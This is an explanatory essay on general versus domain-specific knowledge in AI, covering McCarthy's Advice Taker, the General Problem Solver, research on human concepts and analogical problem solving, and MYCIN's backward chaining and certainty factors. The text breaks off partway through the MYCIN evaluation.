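# General and specialised knowledge in artificial intelligence: human-like concepts versus domain-restricted systems

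## What is meant by general and special knowledge

In artificial intelligence, general knowledge means facts and concepts that apply across many subjects, such as the fact that dropped objects fall. Special knowledge means the facts, rules and methods that apply within one subject, such as the rules for choosing an antibiotic. Researchers have argued since the late 1950s about how much of each a program needs. People approach unfamiliar problems by adapting and combining a broad range of ideas, and some researchers conclude that a generally intelligent program would need to do something similar. Others answer that for decades nearly all the programs that matched human experts were specialists, and that their skill came from detailed knowledge of one domain. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have reopened the argument because a single model can now handle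 questions on law, chemistry and cookery.

### Concepts, knowledge bases, inference and ontologies

A concept is a mental or computational unit that groups things, events or relations and supports inferences about them. In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) argues that if John knows that the pen is on the desk, he must have separate concepts of a pen, of a desk and of one thing being on another. John must also be able to recombine these concepts, so someone who could make no sense of a pen on the floor, or of a cup on the desk, would not really have them. A person's conceptual system is all of their concepts and the connections between them.

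The kind of AI program that dominated the field until the 1990s keeps what it has been given in a knowledge base, which is a collection of statements. A household robot's knowledge base might state that the milk is in the fridge, that the fridge is in the kitchen, and that if one thing is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first is also inside the third. An inference procedure draws conclusions from these statements, such as that the milk is in the kitchen. The procedure contains no information about milk, and it would work just as well on statements about files and folders.

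An ontology is the explicit list of the kinds of things and relations that a knowledge base can represent. The robot's ontology has objects, containers, rooms and the relation "in", but no times. The robot therefore can't represent the fact that the milk went into the fridge three weeks ago, and no inference procedure will let it work out that the milk is probably off. Knowledge representation is the study of how to store knowledge so that a program can draw conclusions like these, and much of the work is choosing the ontology.

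The programmer has a rich concept of milk, while the robot has only a symbol spelled "milk". Kirsh points out that AI researchers rarely distinguished between the two. On his account, a symbol amounts to a concept only if it plays a part in a network of abilities to reason, perceive and act.

### Methods, general knowledge and special knowledge

Suppose a plumber is looking for the source of a drip from a kitchen ceiling. She shuts off half the pipework, sees whether the dripping stops, and then halves the suspect part again. This method is general because it contains no facts about pipes or cables, and an electrician can use it to find a dead connector in a long cable. The plumber also knows that water runs downwards, that the leak may be some way from the drip, and that the owner doesn't want the floorboards taken up. This is general knowledge, and it is mostly common sense, which nearly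 everyone knows and rarely states. She may also know that one make of joint tends to crack at the collar, which is special knowledge.

General and special knowledge differ in degree. Most adults know that heat kills germs, fewer know that some bacterial spores survive boiling, and very few know which ones. General methods differ from general knowledge because they contain no facts, but the word "general" is used for both, and people in the debate often shift from one to the other.

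In 1987 Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two of the main figures in the dispute, wrote that "generality is not enough". They were criticising reliance on general methods, though out of context the remark looks like an attack on broad knowledge. They argued that a program with only general methods has too little to narrow its search for a solution. Remembering takes much less work than searching, which is why everybody knows about electricity although few people have flown a kite in a thunderstorm. Both men wanted programs to have a great deal of common sense as well as special knowledge, and Lenat's Cyc project was an attempt to write that common sense down by hand.

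People have also held other combinations of these views. Expert systems, programs that store the rules and facts of human specialists, relied on special knowledge but processed it with a simple inference procedure that would work on any subject. So even the most specialised of these programs contained a general method, though its builders did not expect much from it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the whole framework. He held, in Kirsh's summary, that layers of carefully tuned control systems could produce most intelligent behaviour without any stored concepts.

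### The Advice Taker

The proposal for a program with common sense goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described the Advice Taker, a program he had not yet built. A user would improve its behaviour by giving it statements in formal logic, without needing to know much about its inner workings. McCarthy defined common sense in a program as the ability to deduce, without being prompted, a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of its existing knowledge and of any new statement a user gives it.

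His example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The premises state that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. They add that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

1. The man is at the desk, and the desk and the car are both in a place where one can walk, so he can walk to the car.
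2. Once he is at the car, he can drive from home to the airport, since both are in a place where one can drive.
3. If one action leads to a second situation, and another action leads from there to a third, then doing both in order leads to the third. Walking and then driving therefore gets him to the airport.
4. He wants to be at the airport, so he should do the first step, which is to walk to the car.

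Only two of the argument's seventeen premises are specific to the situation, namely that the man is at his desk and that he wants to be at the airport. McCarthy expected any machine that could find its way around as well as a person to have the other fifteen in memory.

He said it would be cheating to store the sentence "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" in that memory. With *n* known places in the county there are *n*(*n* − 1) such sentences, or 999,000 for a thousand places, and nobody memorises them all. The same information follows from a thousand sentences that each say one place is in the county, one sentence saying that the county is drivable, and one rule about driving. General knowledge is appealing in large part because a few broad statements can replace a huge number of narrow ones, including ones that nobody thought of beforehand.

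The inference procedure in this design deliberately only writes down immediate consequences and uses no hints about the subject matter. McCarthy placed the intelligence in the choice of premises. The program would first look for anything filed under "wanting to be at the airport", then under "wanting to be somewhere", then under "wanting something", collecting useful statements at each level.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who discussed the paper when McCarthy presented it, said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He found the example unrealistic, since a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and time is left out entirely. His main objection concerned how a machine given millions of facts would pick out the few that matter. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the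 irrelevant. McCarthy replied that he had never meant the example as a practical problem. He thought the conceptual difficulties already arose in this toy case, and that once researchers had solved them, they could easily add complexity.

The goal remained far off for a long time, as Bar-Hillel had argued. In 1987, McCarthy wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that the problem of generality was "almost as unsolved as ever". Nobody knew how to make a database of common sense that any program could consult. But this is weak evidence against the idea, because hardly anyone had tried it. The main attempt McCarthy recalled from the years after his proposal was a 1964 Harvard doctoral thesis. He had not built the program himself because he first wanted to learn how to express common sense in logic.

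### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer J. C. Shaw, pursued a general method for solving problems. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, whose first version dated from 1957. Its central procedure, means-ends analysis, compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and chooses an action that tends to reduce that kind of difference. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a table of connections links each kind of difference to the actions that may help. If the chosen action can't be applied to the present state, GPS sets a new goal of making it applicable and repeats the procedure for that goal.

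A problem from Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, shows the idea. The program has to turn the formula R · (¬P ⊃ Q), meaning "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) · R, meaning "Q or P, and R". Means-ends analysis can solve it in three rewrites:

1. The two halves stand in the wrong order. A rule for "and" allows a swap, which gives (¬P ⊃ Q) · R.
2. The left half has an "if–then" where the goal has an "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives (P ∨ Q) · R.
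3. P and Q are now in the wrong order. A swap rule for "or" gives (Q ∨ P) · R, and no difference remains.

The procedure contains nothing specific to logic. Newell separated the general part, GPS-Core, from what he called task environments, which each held the details of one class of problem. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the logic environment took up 2,100. Another environment took up 900 words and was for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries.

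GPS's knowledge of a subject was in its environment, which a person had to write for each new subject. The environment included the objects and actions, the kinds of difference to look for, the order in which to tackle them, and the table of connections, which held much of the insight into a problem. GPS worked in one environment at a time. Newell explains that when the subject changed, a routine cleared the cells that held the old environment so that leftover material could not interfere. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that GPS could not use an idea from logic to help with the river crossing. GPS combined a general method with special knowledge, but it had no general knowledge that its environments could share.

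McCarthy gave two reasons why GPS did not turn out to be general. First, its designers represented a problem as one of transforming one expression into another by a set of allowed rules, and problems do not take that form in general. Second, most human common sense cannot be written simply as rules of that kind. An example from elsewhere in the same essay illustrates the second reason. The fact that colliding objects make a noise can help someone make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain a silence. A plain statement of this fact supports all four uses, but a transformation rule captures only one at a time.

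McCarthy, who had a rival approach, credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the domain. Newell continued to pursue generality. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent much of his later career identifying and overcoming the inflexibilities of these early programs, and in his last decade concentrated on a successor called Soar.

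### The turn to particular domains

In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a uniform procedure for proving theorems, and many researchers thought they now had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Newell (1981) recalled in *The Knowledge Level* that within about five years it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or handle tasks such as planning a robot's movements. Researchers reacted with the slogan "uniform procedures will not work". Newell thought that many of his colleagues drew too broad a lesson when they decided that logic was bad for artificial intelligence altogether. That conclusion again confuses methods with knowledge, because the failure of one way of searching for proofs is weak evidence against storing facts as logical sentences.

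Meanwhile a group at Stanford was getting results from special knowledge with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. In *On Generality of Problem Solving*, a talk given in 1968, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) generalised from DENDRAL that knowledge is power. They also presented a design for a general problem solver based on the "big switch" theory, according to which a program becomes general by containing many specialists and passing each problem to the right one.

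*A Review of Knowledge Based Problem Solving*, by Stefik and Martin (1977), opens by stating that it was "generally accepted" that programs need a wealth of domain-specific knowledge to perform well in complex domains. Stefik and Martin belonged to the same Stanford project, so they were not neutral judges of what the field accepted. In the same year, Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* described the work of the "knowledge engineer", who applies the field's tools to difficult practical problems that require experts' knowledge.

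### Two claims that can come apart

The finding that experts rely on special knowledge does not by itself refute the case for general knowledge. A chemist's skill at chemistry may come almost entirely from knowing chemistry, while her ability to cope with a flooded laboratory comes from other knowledge. The case for general knowledge rests on one claim about people and another about programs.

The claim that broad, flexible concepts underlie human problem solving belongs to psychology. It would be in doubt if people carried very little from one kind of problem to another and did well only where they had practised.

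The claim about programs is that they need the same kind of concepts as people to be generally capable. McCarthy (2000) held a version of this claim in *Concepts of Logical AI*. He thought human-level artificial intelligence requires programs that can handle the "common sense informatic situation", in which the facts are incomplete and nobody has settled in advance which of them are relevant. The claim about programs does not follow from the claim about people. A big switch with enough specialists behind it might handle most requests. Brooks might be right that much intelligent behaviour needs no concepts. A program might also become generally capable in a way that barely resembles human thought.

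The claim about programs is also harder to test, because a program can use a symbol without having the concept. It could answer a question about a pen on a desk correctly by repeating a stored phrase. Better evidence would come from problems that require a program to combine familiar pieces in ways its builders did not prepare for, as Kirsh's test requires of John.

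## How human concepts help people solve unfamiliar problems

One claim is that people cope with new problems because their concepts are broad and easy to adapt. Research on how people group things and carry ideas from one subject to another supports this claim. Most of the evidence against it comes from studies of experts, whose skills are much narrower than they look.

### How concepts stretch

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and confirm faster that a robin is a bird. Such findings count against the long-held philosophical view that a concept is a definition, as when "bachelor" means an unmarried man. One explanation is that people organise everyday categories around a prototype, a summary of the features that members tend to share, and count anything similar enough to it as a member. They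 can then classify unfamiliar things that a definition might not have covered. A traveller who sees a kiwi for the first time can tell that it is some sort of bird and guess that it lays eggs.

Typicality ratings can't establish what a concept consists of. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know exactly what makes a number odd.

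Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that any two things are similar in endless ways. A plum and a lawnmower, to take their example, both weigh less than ten tonnes. Similarity is only useful once people have picked out the features that matter, and Murphy and Medin argued that people use background theories to do this. By a theory they meant any connected set of explanations, however rough. Suppose a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool with his clothes on. The other guests may well conclude that he is drunk, though their concept of a drunk person probably doesn't include jumping into pools fully dressed. They apply the concept because drunkenness would explain the jump. On this view, people can apply a concept to cases that seem unlike anything they have met before, as long as they can explain the connection.

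People also make up categories on the spot. Lawrence Barsalou's *Ad Hoc Categories* (1983) studied groupings that serve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale. Children, pets, cash and photograph albums have little in common except that people might save them from a burning house. Barsalou found that these improvised categories have good and bad examples, just as fruit and furniture do, but are much less established in memory. People think of fewer examples when given the category's name, and they are less likely to think of the category when they see the examples. Someone who sees only the objects may therefore never think of the category, even though they could build it if they had the goal.

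George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract subjects by borrowing structure from physical ones. English speakers say that prices rise and fall, and Lakoff and Johnson traced this to the experience of seeing a pile get higher as things are added to it. People can then use the borrowed structure to make inferences. If a love affair is a journey, it can reach a crossroads, and the couple may find that they can't turn back. Most of the book's evidence consists of English expressions like these, which is a weakness because a person can say that prices are rising without thinking about height.

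A familiar picture can help people solve some problems in a new subject and be of little use for others. Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner (1983) studied how people reason about simple electrical circuits. People who pictured the current as flowing water did better when a circuit combined several batteries, and people who pictured it as a moving crowd did better when it combined several resistors. If a resistor is a gate that the crowd has to squeeze through, two gates side by side clearly let more people through than one.

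### The radiation problem

A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. A ray will destroy the tumour at high intensity, but also the healthy tissue it passes through. At low intensity it harms neither. How can a doctor use the ray to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used the psychologist Karl Duncker's problem of treating a tumour with rays to test whether people can borrow a solution from a distant subject. The solution that interested them was to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour gets the full dose. Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on each road will go off if a large force passes. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together.

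The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays, but the mines threaten the army, while the rays threaten the tissue around them. A reader also has to turn "capture" into "destroy" and work out that rays can come from several machines. Having to adapt the solution in these ways makes this a fair test of flexible concepts.

The percentages below include partial solutions, which at least had the rays coming from different directions.

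| Experiment | What participants had | Participants | Gave the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | No story | 50 | 8% |
| II | Fortress story and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| II | Parade story and a hint to use it | 45 | 49% |
| IV | Fortress story among two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| IV | Fortress story among two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| V | Fortress story alone, before a hint | 37 | 43% |
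| V | The same people, after a hint | 37 | 76% |

In the parade story, the general sends his men down the same roads in the same small groups, but only to put on a show that the whole country can see. The solution is nearly identical but the problem is quite different, and this story helped people less. They were evidently using more than the idea of splitting things up.

Experiment IV separates having knowledge from using it. Participants memorised three stories in what they took to be a memory test, and after a short break they tried the radiation problem. Some of them got one extra sentence saying that one of the stories might contain a hint, but not which story or how to use it. Eleven of the twelve people who got this sentence found the solution, compared with three of the fifteen who didn't. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they hadn't considered using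 the stories, so Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one person had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 propositions. People without the hint knew the relevant story and were capable of applying it, but almost none of them thought to use it.

These groups are small, and the size of the gap varies. With no other stories to distract them, 43% of participants in Experiment V found the solution before the hint, two of them before they had seen the story. The difference between this 43% and the 20% in Experiment IV could be due to chance. Pedone (2001) reports that, across the 1980 experiments and a 1983 series, typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story from a very different subject, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison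 in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made a significant difference.

Later researchers looked for ways to get people to notice the connection unaided. According to Needham and Begg (1991), Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that people reliably noticed it after reading two analogous stories instead of one. But Spencer and Weisberg (1986) saw no such effect when a new experimenter handed out the problem in a different ink and typeface. If that is right, people had succeeded earlier partly because they could tell from the setting that the two tasks belonged together. Needham and Begg also report that Catrambone and Holyoak got higher solution rates with three stories than with one, but only if people made specific comparisons between them.

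An unsolved problem may prepare people to notice an answer in some circumstances but not in others. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people insight problems and then let them come across useful analogies during other tasks. They solved more of the problems, even though nobody told them that the analogies were relevant. But in Gick and Holyoak's Experiment V, people who had already struggled with the radiation problem were no more likely to use the story than people who read it first.

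In a review of earlier work, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often solve exercises by analogy with worked examples. They do this much less often when the example comes from another subject and looks different on the surface. This is a problem for the argument that broad knowledge helps, because the most valuable analogies for an unfamiliar problem may come from distant subjects.

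The low figures don't show that people rarely find useful analogies. The experiments measure how often people retrieve one particular story that a psychologist has chosen, while a person with a real problem can draw on a lifetime of memories, any of several of which might help. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants said he got the answer from an advertisement about a company that mends expensive light bulbs by shining lasers through the glass from all sides. He had also read the fortress story, so nobody can say which of the two gave him the answer.

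Analogies can also do harm. In Experiment II, 28% of the people with no story suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. In Experiment III, participants had to invent their own plan for the general, and 24 proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of these 24 went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading it out doesn't work, because the healthy tissue would still get the same dose as the tumour.

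### The narrowness of expert skill

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about the same number of moves as weaker players. Unlike the weaker players, though, the masters could glance at a position for a few seconds and then set it up again almost perfectly.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each saw a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

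Chase and Simon proposed that chess masters recognise familiar clusters of pieces, which they called chunks. Masters can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory, the same as other people, but if each chunk contains four or five pieces, they can remember 20 pieces or more. A random board has few familiar clusters, so masters have to remember single pieces like anybody else.

The finding about random boards came from only three players, and it turned out to be slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest. The exception was the 1973 study, in which the master placed two pieces and the beginner three. The advantage is small, however. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players,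 is worth about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon point out that the chunk theory predicts a small advantage, because a random board will contain a few familiar clusters by accident. They also cite a 1927 study in which top masters did better than other people on tests with chess material but no better on tests without it.

Physics experts differ from beginners in how they see a problem as well as in what they can remember. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on slopes in one pile and problems about rotating discs in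 another. The doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but fell under the same law, such as the conservation of energy. They also took longer, spending 45 seconds on each problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

To check this, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects independently of the physical laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice grouped the problems by their objects, and put two under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor grouped all but one by the law that Chi and colleagues had intended. A fourth-year undergraduate combined the two approaches, grouping the problems by law but splitting those about forces into separate piles by object.

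In another part of the study, two experts and two novices talked for three minutes about problems involving an inclined plane. One novice listed the angle of the slope, the mass of the block, its height and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One of the experts began with the two laws that might apply and gave the conditions for using each. The novice knew which details to look for but had few ideas about how to use them.

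This study led to many others, in physics and elsewhere. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They found a large overlap between the better introductory students and graduate students, so experts and novices differ less sharply than the original study, with eight people in each group, suggested.

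The physics results complicate the choice between general and specialised knowledge. Conservation of energy is specialised knowledge, since using it well takes years of training, but it is also very broad, covering falling blocks, springs and anything else that stores or releases energy. A physicist can apply it straight away to an unfamiliar machine. In this case, learning more about one subject makes a person more flexible.

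### A memory for digits

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) shows how narrow a skill can be. Its participant, SF, was a college student who could at first repeat back about seven digits, as most people can. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how SF, a good long-distance runner, learned to remember longer lists of random digits. An experimenter read out the digits at one per second. If SF repeated them all in order, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his score jumped, and he reported for the first time that he was turning digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some sequences can't be times,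 so he later added other codes, such as remembering 896 as a very old man of 89.6 years. After six months, about 65% of the sequences were running times and 25% were ages.

When the experimenters tested SF on random consonants, his span was still about seven, so he had not enlarged his short-term memory. *Can short-term memory be trained?* likewise finds little evidence that short-term capacity grows with practice, and attributes the gains in SF and similar cases to the use of long-term memory. The method can be taught. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two people with average spans learned to memorise lists of 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or concrete nouns.

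Psychologists often cite SF, with good reason, as evidence that practice in one task doesn't transfer to another. But what he did on the fifth day looks more like evidence that knowledge can transfer. He found a new use for his knowledge of running in a task that had nothing to do with athletics. The skill he built this way was narrow because it relied on treating items as running times, which doesn't work for consonants. His case is strong evidence against the idea that practice strengthens a general mental faculty, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people solve new problems by applying old concepts in new ways.

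*Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* provides more direct evidence about the all-purpose faculty. Working memory is the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about. Training it raised participants' average digit span from 8.1 to 8.6 but did not make them better at analogies.

Studies of experts are of limited use for understanding how people solve unfamiliar problems. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988), a review of the field, describes a typical experiment, in which experts and beginners get the same problems and the experts find them easy. The usual hypothesis is that the experts have met many similar problems before, so they can recognise the type and recall how to solve it, while a beginner has to search for a solution. This explains well why experts succeed on familiar kinds of problem, but it explains little about what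 anyone does when recognition fails, which is when broad concepts are meant to help.

### Scattered knowledge

Murphy and Medin's account relies on people having theories that hold their concepts together. Leiser (2001), in *Scattered naive theories*, doubts that concepts hold together much outside a person's area of expertise. He had interviewed many people about everyday matters such as illness, the weather and dieting, and was struck by how poorly they justified what they said and how often they changed their minds when he pressed them.

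In one interview about catching a cold, the person said that colds come from going out in cold weather without proper clothes, and denied that germs had anything to do with it. A moment later, they came up with the idea that the body is so busy warming itself that germs get in and cause the cold. When asked, they said they hadn't always thought this. They had always dressed warmly on cool nights without thinking about why.

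Leiser argues that no process in long-term memory checks beliefs against each other. People notice a conflict between two beliefs only when both are in working memory at once, and working memory holds only a few. People's knowledge is therefore coherent only in small patches. The main exceptions are subjects that a culture has already organised and skills that people practise often with good feedback.

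A second example concerns what makes a couple stable, a question young adults think about a great deal. Participants listed men and women they knew and judged which pairs would make lasting couples. They answered confidently but could hardly explain their answers. When asked for a general rule, nearly all said that partners should be similar, but they took this back after finding that it rarely fitted the couples they knew. Many ended up saying that love is a kind of chemistry.

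Leiser cites a similar finding about moving objects. People predicted the path an object would take and then watched animations of different paths. They judged their own predictions unnatural and picked out the correct motion. So the same person can have good knowledge in one form and bad knowledge in another, and the form of the question determines which they use.

Leiser's examples come from interviews and he gives no counts, so they show that such muddles occur but not how common they are. They are also compatible with a good deal of flexibility. The person with the theory about colds took two beliefs they had not connected before and combined them into a new explanation within seconds. Leiser thinks the explanation is false, but inventing it still took the kind of recombination described in the case for breadth. His argument does rule out the more ambitious claim that people reason from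 one large, consistent model of the world. If people manage without such a model, it would be odd to insist that a program must have one.

### From having concepts to using them

Having broad concepts doesn't mean that people use them to solve problems. Someone with a rich concept of armies and fortresses might still solve the radiation problem by trying one arrangement of rays after another.

That alternative is the theory of heuristic search, which Newell and Simon developed in parallel with their work on the General Problem Solver. According to the theory, a person picks a possible action, imagines the result, judges whether it is an improvement and backs up if it isn't. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, regards heuristic search as still the centrepiece of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but he calls the theory "seriously incomplete".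 Before people can search, they need a problem space, which consists of a way of representing the situation, a goal, and the set of actions they are prepared to consider. The theory doesn't explain where this space comes from.

A puzzle that VanLehn gave to a nine-year-old girl, whom he calls Cathy, suggests one way that human concepts help people solve unfamiliar problems. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. The solution takes five crossings: the two lighter men go over, the lightest comes back, the heaviest goes over, the middle one comes back, and the two lighter men cross again. Psychologists call such puzzles "knowledge-lean" because the instructions are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

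The instructions leave out a lot. Nobody told Cathy that the men couldn't swim, that there was no bridge, or that an empty boat doesn't cross a river by itself. She asked whether the boat could hold only 200 pounds, but didn't ask about the current. After that, she mentioned only crossings that the rules allow. Her search was easy because her ordinary knowledge of boats, rivers and puzzles had already reduced the problem to a few possible moves. Cathy is one child and the puzzle is simple, but anyone who solves it from those instructions has to supply the missing facts.

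Ordinary concepts can also set up the wrong problem space. VanLehn describes another classic puzzle, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using a few objects, including a box of tacks. The answer is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People get stuck because they see the box as a container for tacks. As with the fortress story, they don't think to use something they already know, in this case that a box can support things.

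People's reports are poor evidence of which process they used. Some participants listed neat correspondences between the fortress and the tumour, but Gick and Holyoak noted that they might have worked these out afterwards to justify an answer they already had. Experiments that control who has the knowledge are better evidence. In Experiment II, people with the story and the hint found the solution about nine times as often as people with neither, and it's hard to see how a search that didn't use the story could produce that difference.

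Experiments show, about as firmly as anything in psychology has been shown, that people can solve a problem using a concept from a distant subject. But at least in the laboratory, they don't often find the right concept without help. In familiar domains, they rely mainly on patterns they have learned there. The strongest part of the case for broad knowledge is a more modest claim, that common sense lets people recognise what a problem is about and which actions are worth considering.

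The Breadth Hypothesis of Lenat and Feigenbaum holds that an intelligent program in an unexpected situation must fall back on general knowledge and draw analogies to distant domains. The human evidence gives good support to the first claim and mixed support to the second. A program could also do better than people. The participants without a hint in Experiment IV failed because they didn't search their memories for a connection, and a program could run that search every time.

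## How a domain-restricted system works and where it breaks

Most expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s covered only one subject each, so they had no distant domains to draw analogies from. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University developed to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. The doctor answered questions about the patient and the laboratory results. MYCIN then listed the bacteria that might be responsible and recommended drugs and doses.

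### Reasoning backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical knowledge consists mainly of if–then rules, which eventually numbered about 500. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical one: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule gives this evidence a strength of 0.6.

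MYCIN applies its rules by backward chaining. It starts from the question it has to answer, finds the rules that could answer it, and treats each condition in those rules as a further question. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces how a consultation begins. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. The top rule recommends a treatment if the patient has an organism that needs treating. MYCIN therefore has to find out whether there is one.
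2. Another rule concludes that an organism needs treating if it is causing significant disease, so this becomes the next question.
3. A further rule concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. MYCIN now needs to know where the sample came from.
4. No rule can work that out, so MYCIN asks the doctor. If the answer is "blood", which is normally sterile, the organism is probably significant and probably needs treating.

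MYCIN uses the *Bacteroides* rule when it has to identify the organism. It asks a question only when a rule needs the answer, so its questions are relevant to the case so far. It asks for laboratory results straight away, but tries to infer matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, before asking about them.

The doctor can type "WHY" instead of answering a question, and MYCIN then displays the rule it is trying to apply. Typing "WHY" again displays the rule that made the first one necessary. In van Melle's example, MYCIN's question is whether the laboratory added a certain enzyme to a blood sample. The answer would help show whether the organism was only a contaminant, which affects whether it is judged to be causing disease and therefore whether to treat it.

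These explanations do not go deeper than the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an analysis of MYCIN, argues that the links between findings and diagnoses are a condensed form of underlying models of disease. Justifying a rule requires those models, which MYCIN does not explicitly contain.

### Combining uncertain evidence

The doctors who supplied the rules used words like "suggests", so MYCIN needed a way to combine uncertain evidence. It gave every conclusion a certainty factor from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). A rule's conditions together were only as certain as the least certain one. In one of Shortliffe's examples, an organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), is probably rod-shaped (0.8) and possibly uses oxygen (0.6), so the combined conditions get 0.6. The rule has a strength of 0.8, so its conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

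Two rules may support the same conclusion. If their certainty factors are *a* and *b*, and both are positive, the combined factor is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). With 0.7 and 0.4 this gives

0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82.

The first rule's conclusion falls 0.3 short of certainty, and the second rule closes 40% of that gap. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, describes several faults in this scheme. Weak evidence adds up quickly, so ten rules that each contribute 0.3 give 0.97. That total may be reasonable if the rules rest on independent findings, but it is misleading if they all reflect the same one. An early version also added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine rules in favour could bring a conclusion to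 0.999, and a single rule against it with a strength of 0.8 would reduce this to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything up to 0.2, so one such rule could cancel any amount of support. The project changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave about 0.99.

The exact certainty factors in MYCIN's rules mattered little. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in all the rules. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in three cases and its treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment changed less often partly because one drug often works against several organisms. The results also suggest that MYCIN's skill came mostly from which findings its rules connected to which organisms, and much less from how finely it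 weighed them.

Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended a similar representation that is based on probability theory and overcomes many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### MYCIN against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a hospital resident and a medical student each read a summary of every case and prescribed a treatment. MYCIN received only the information in those summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received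 brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

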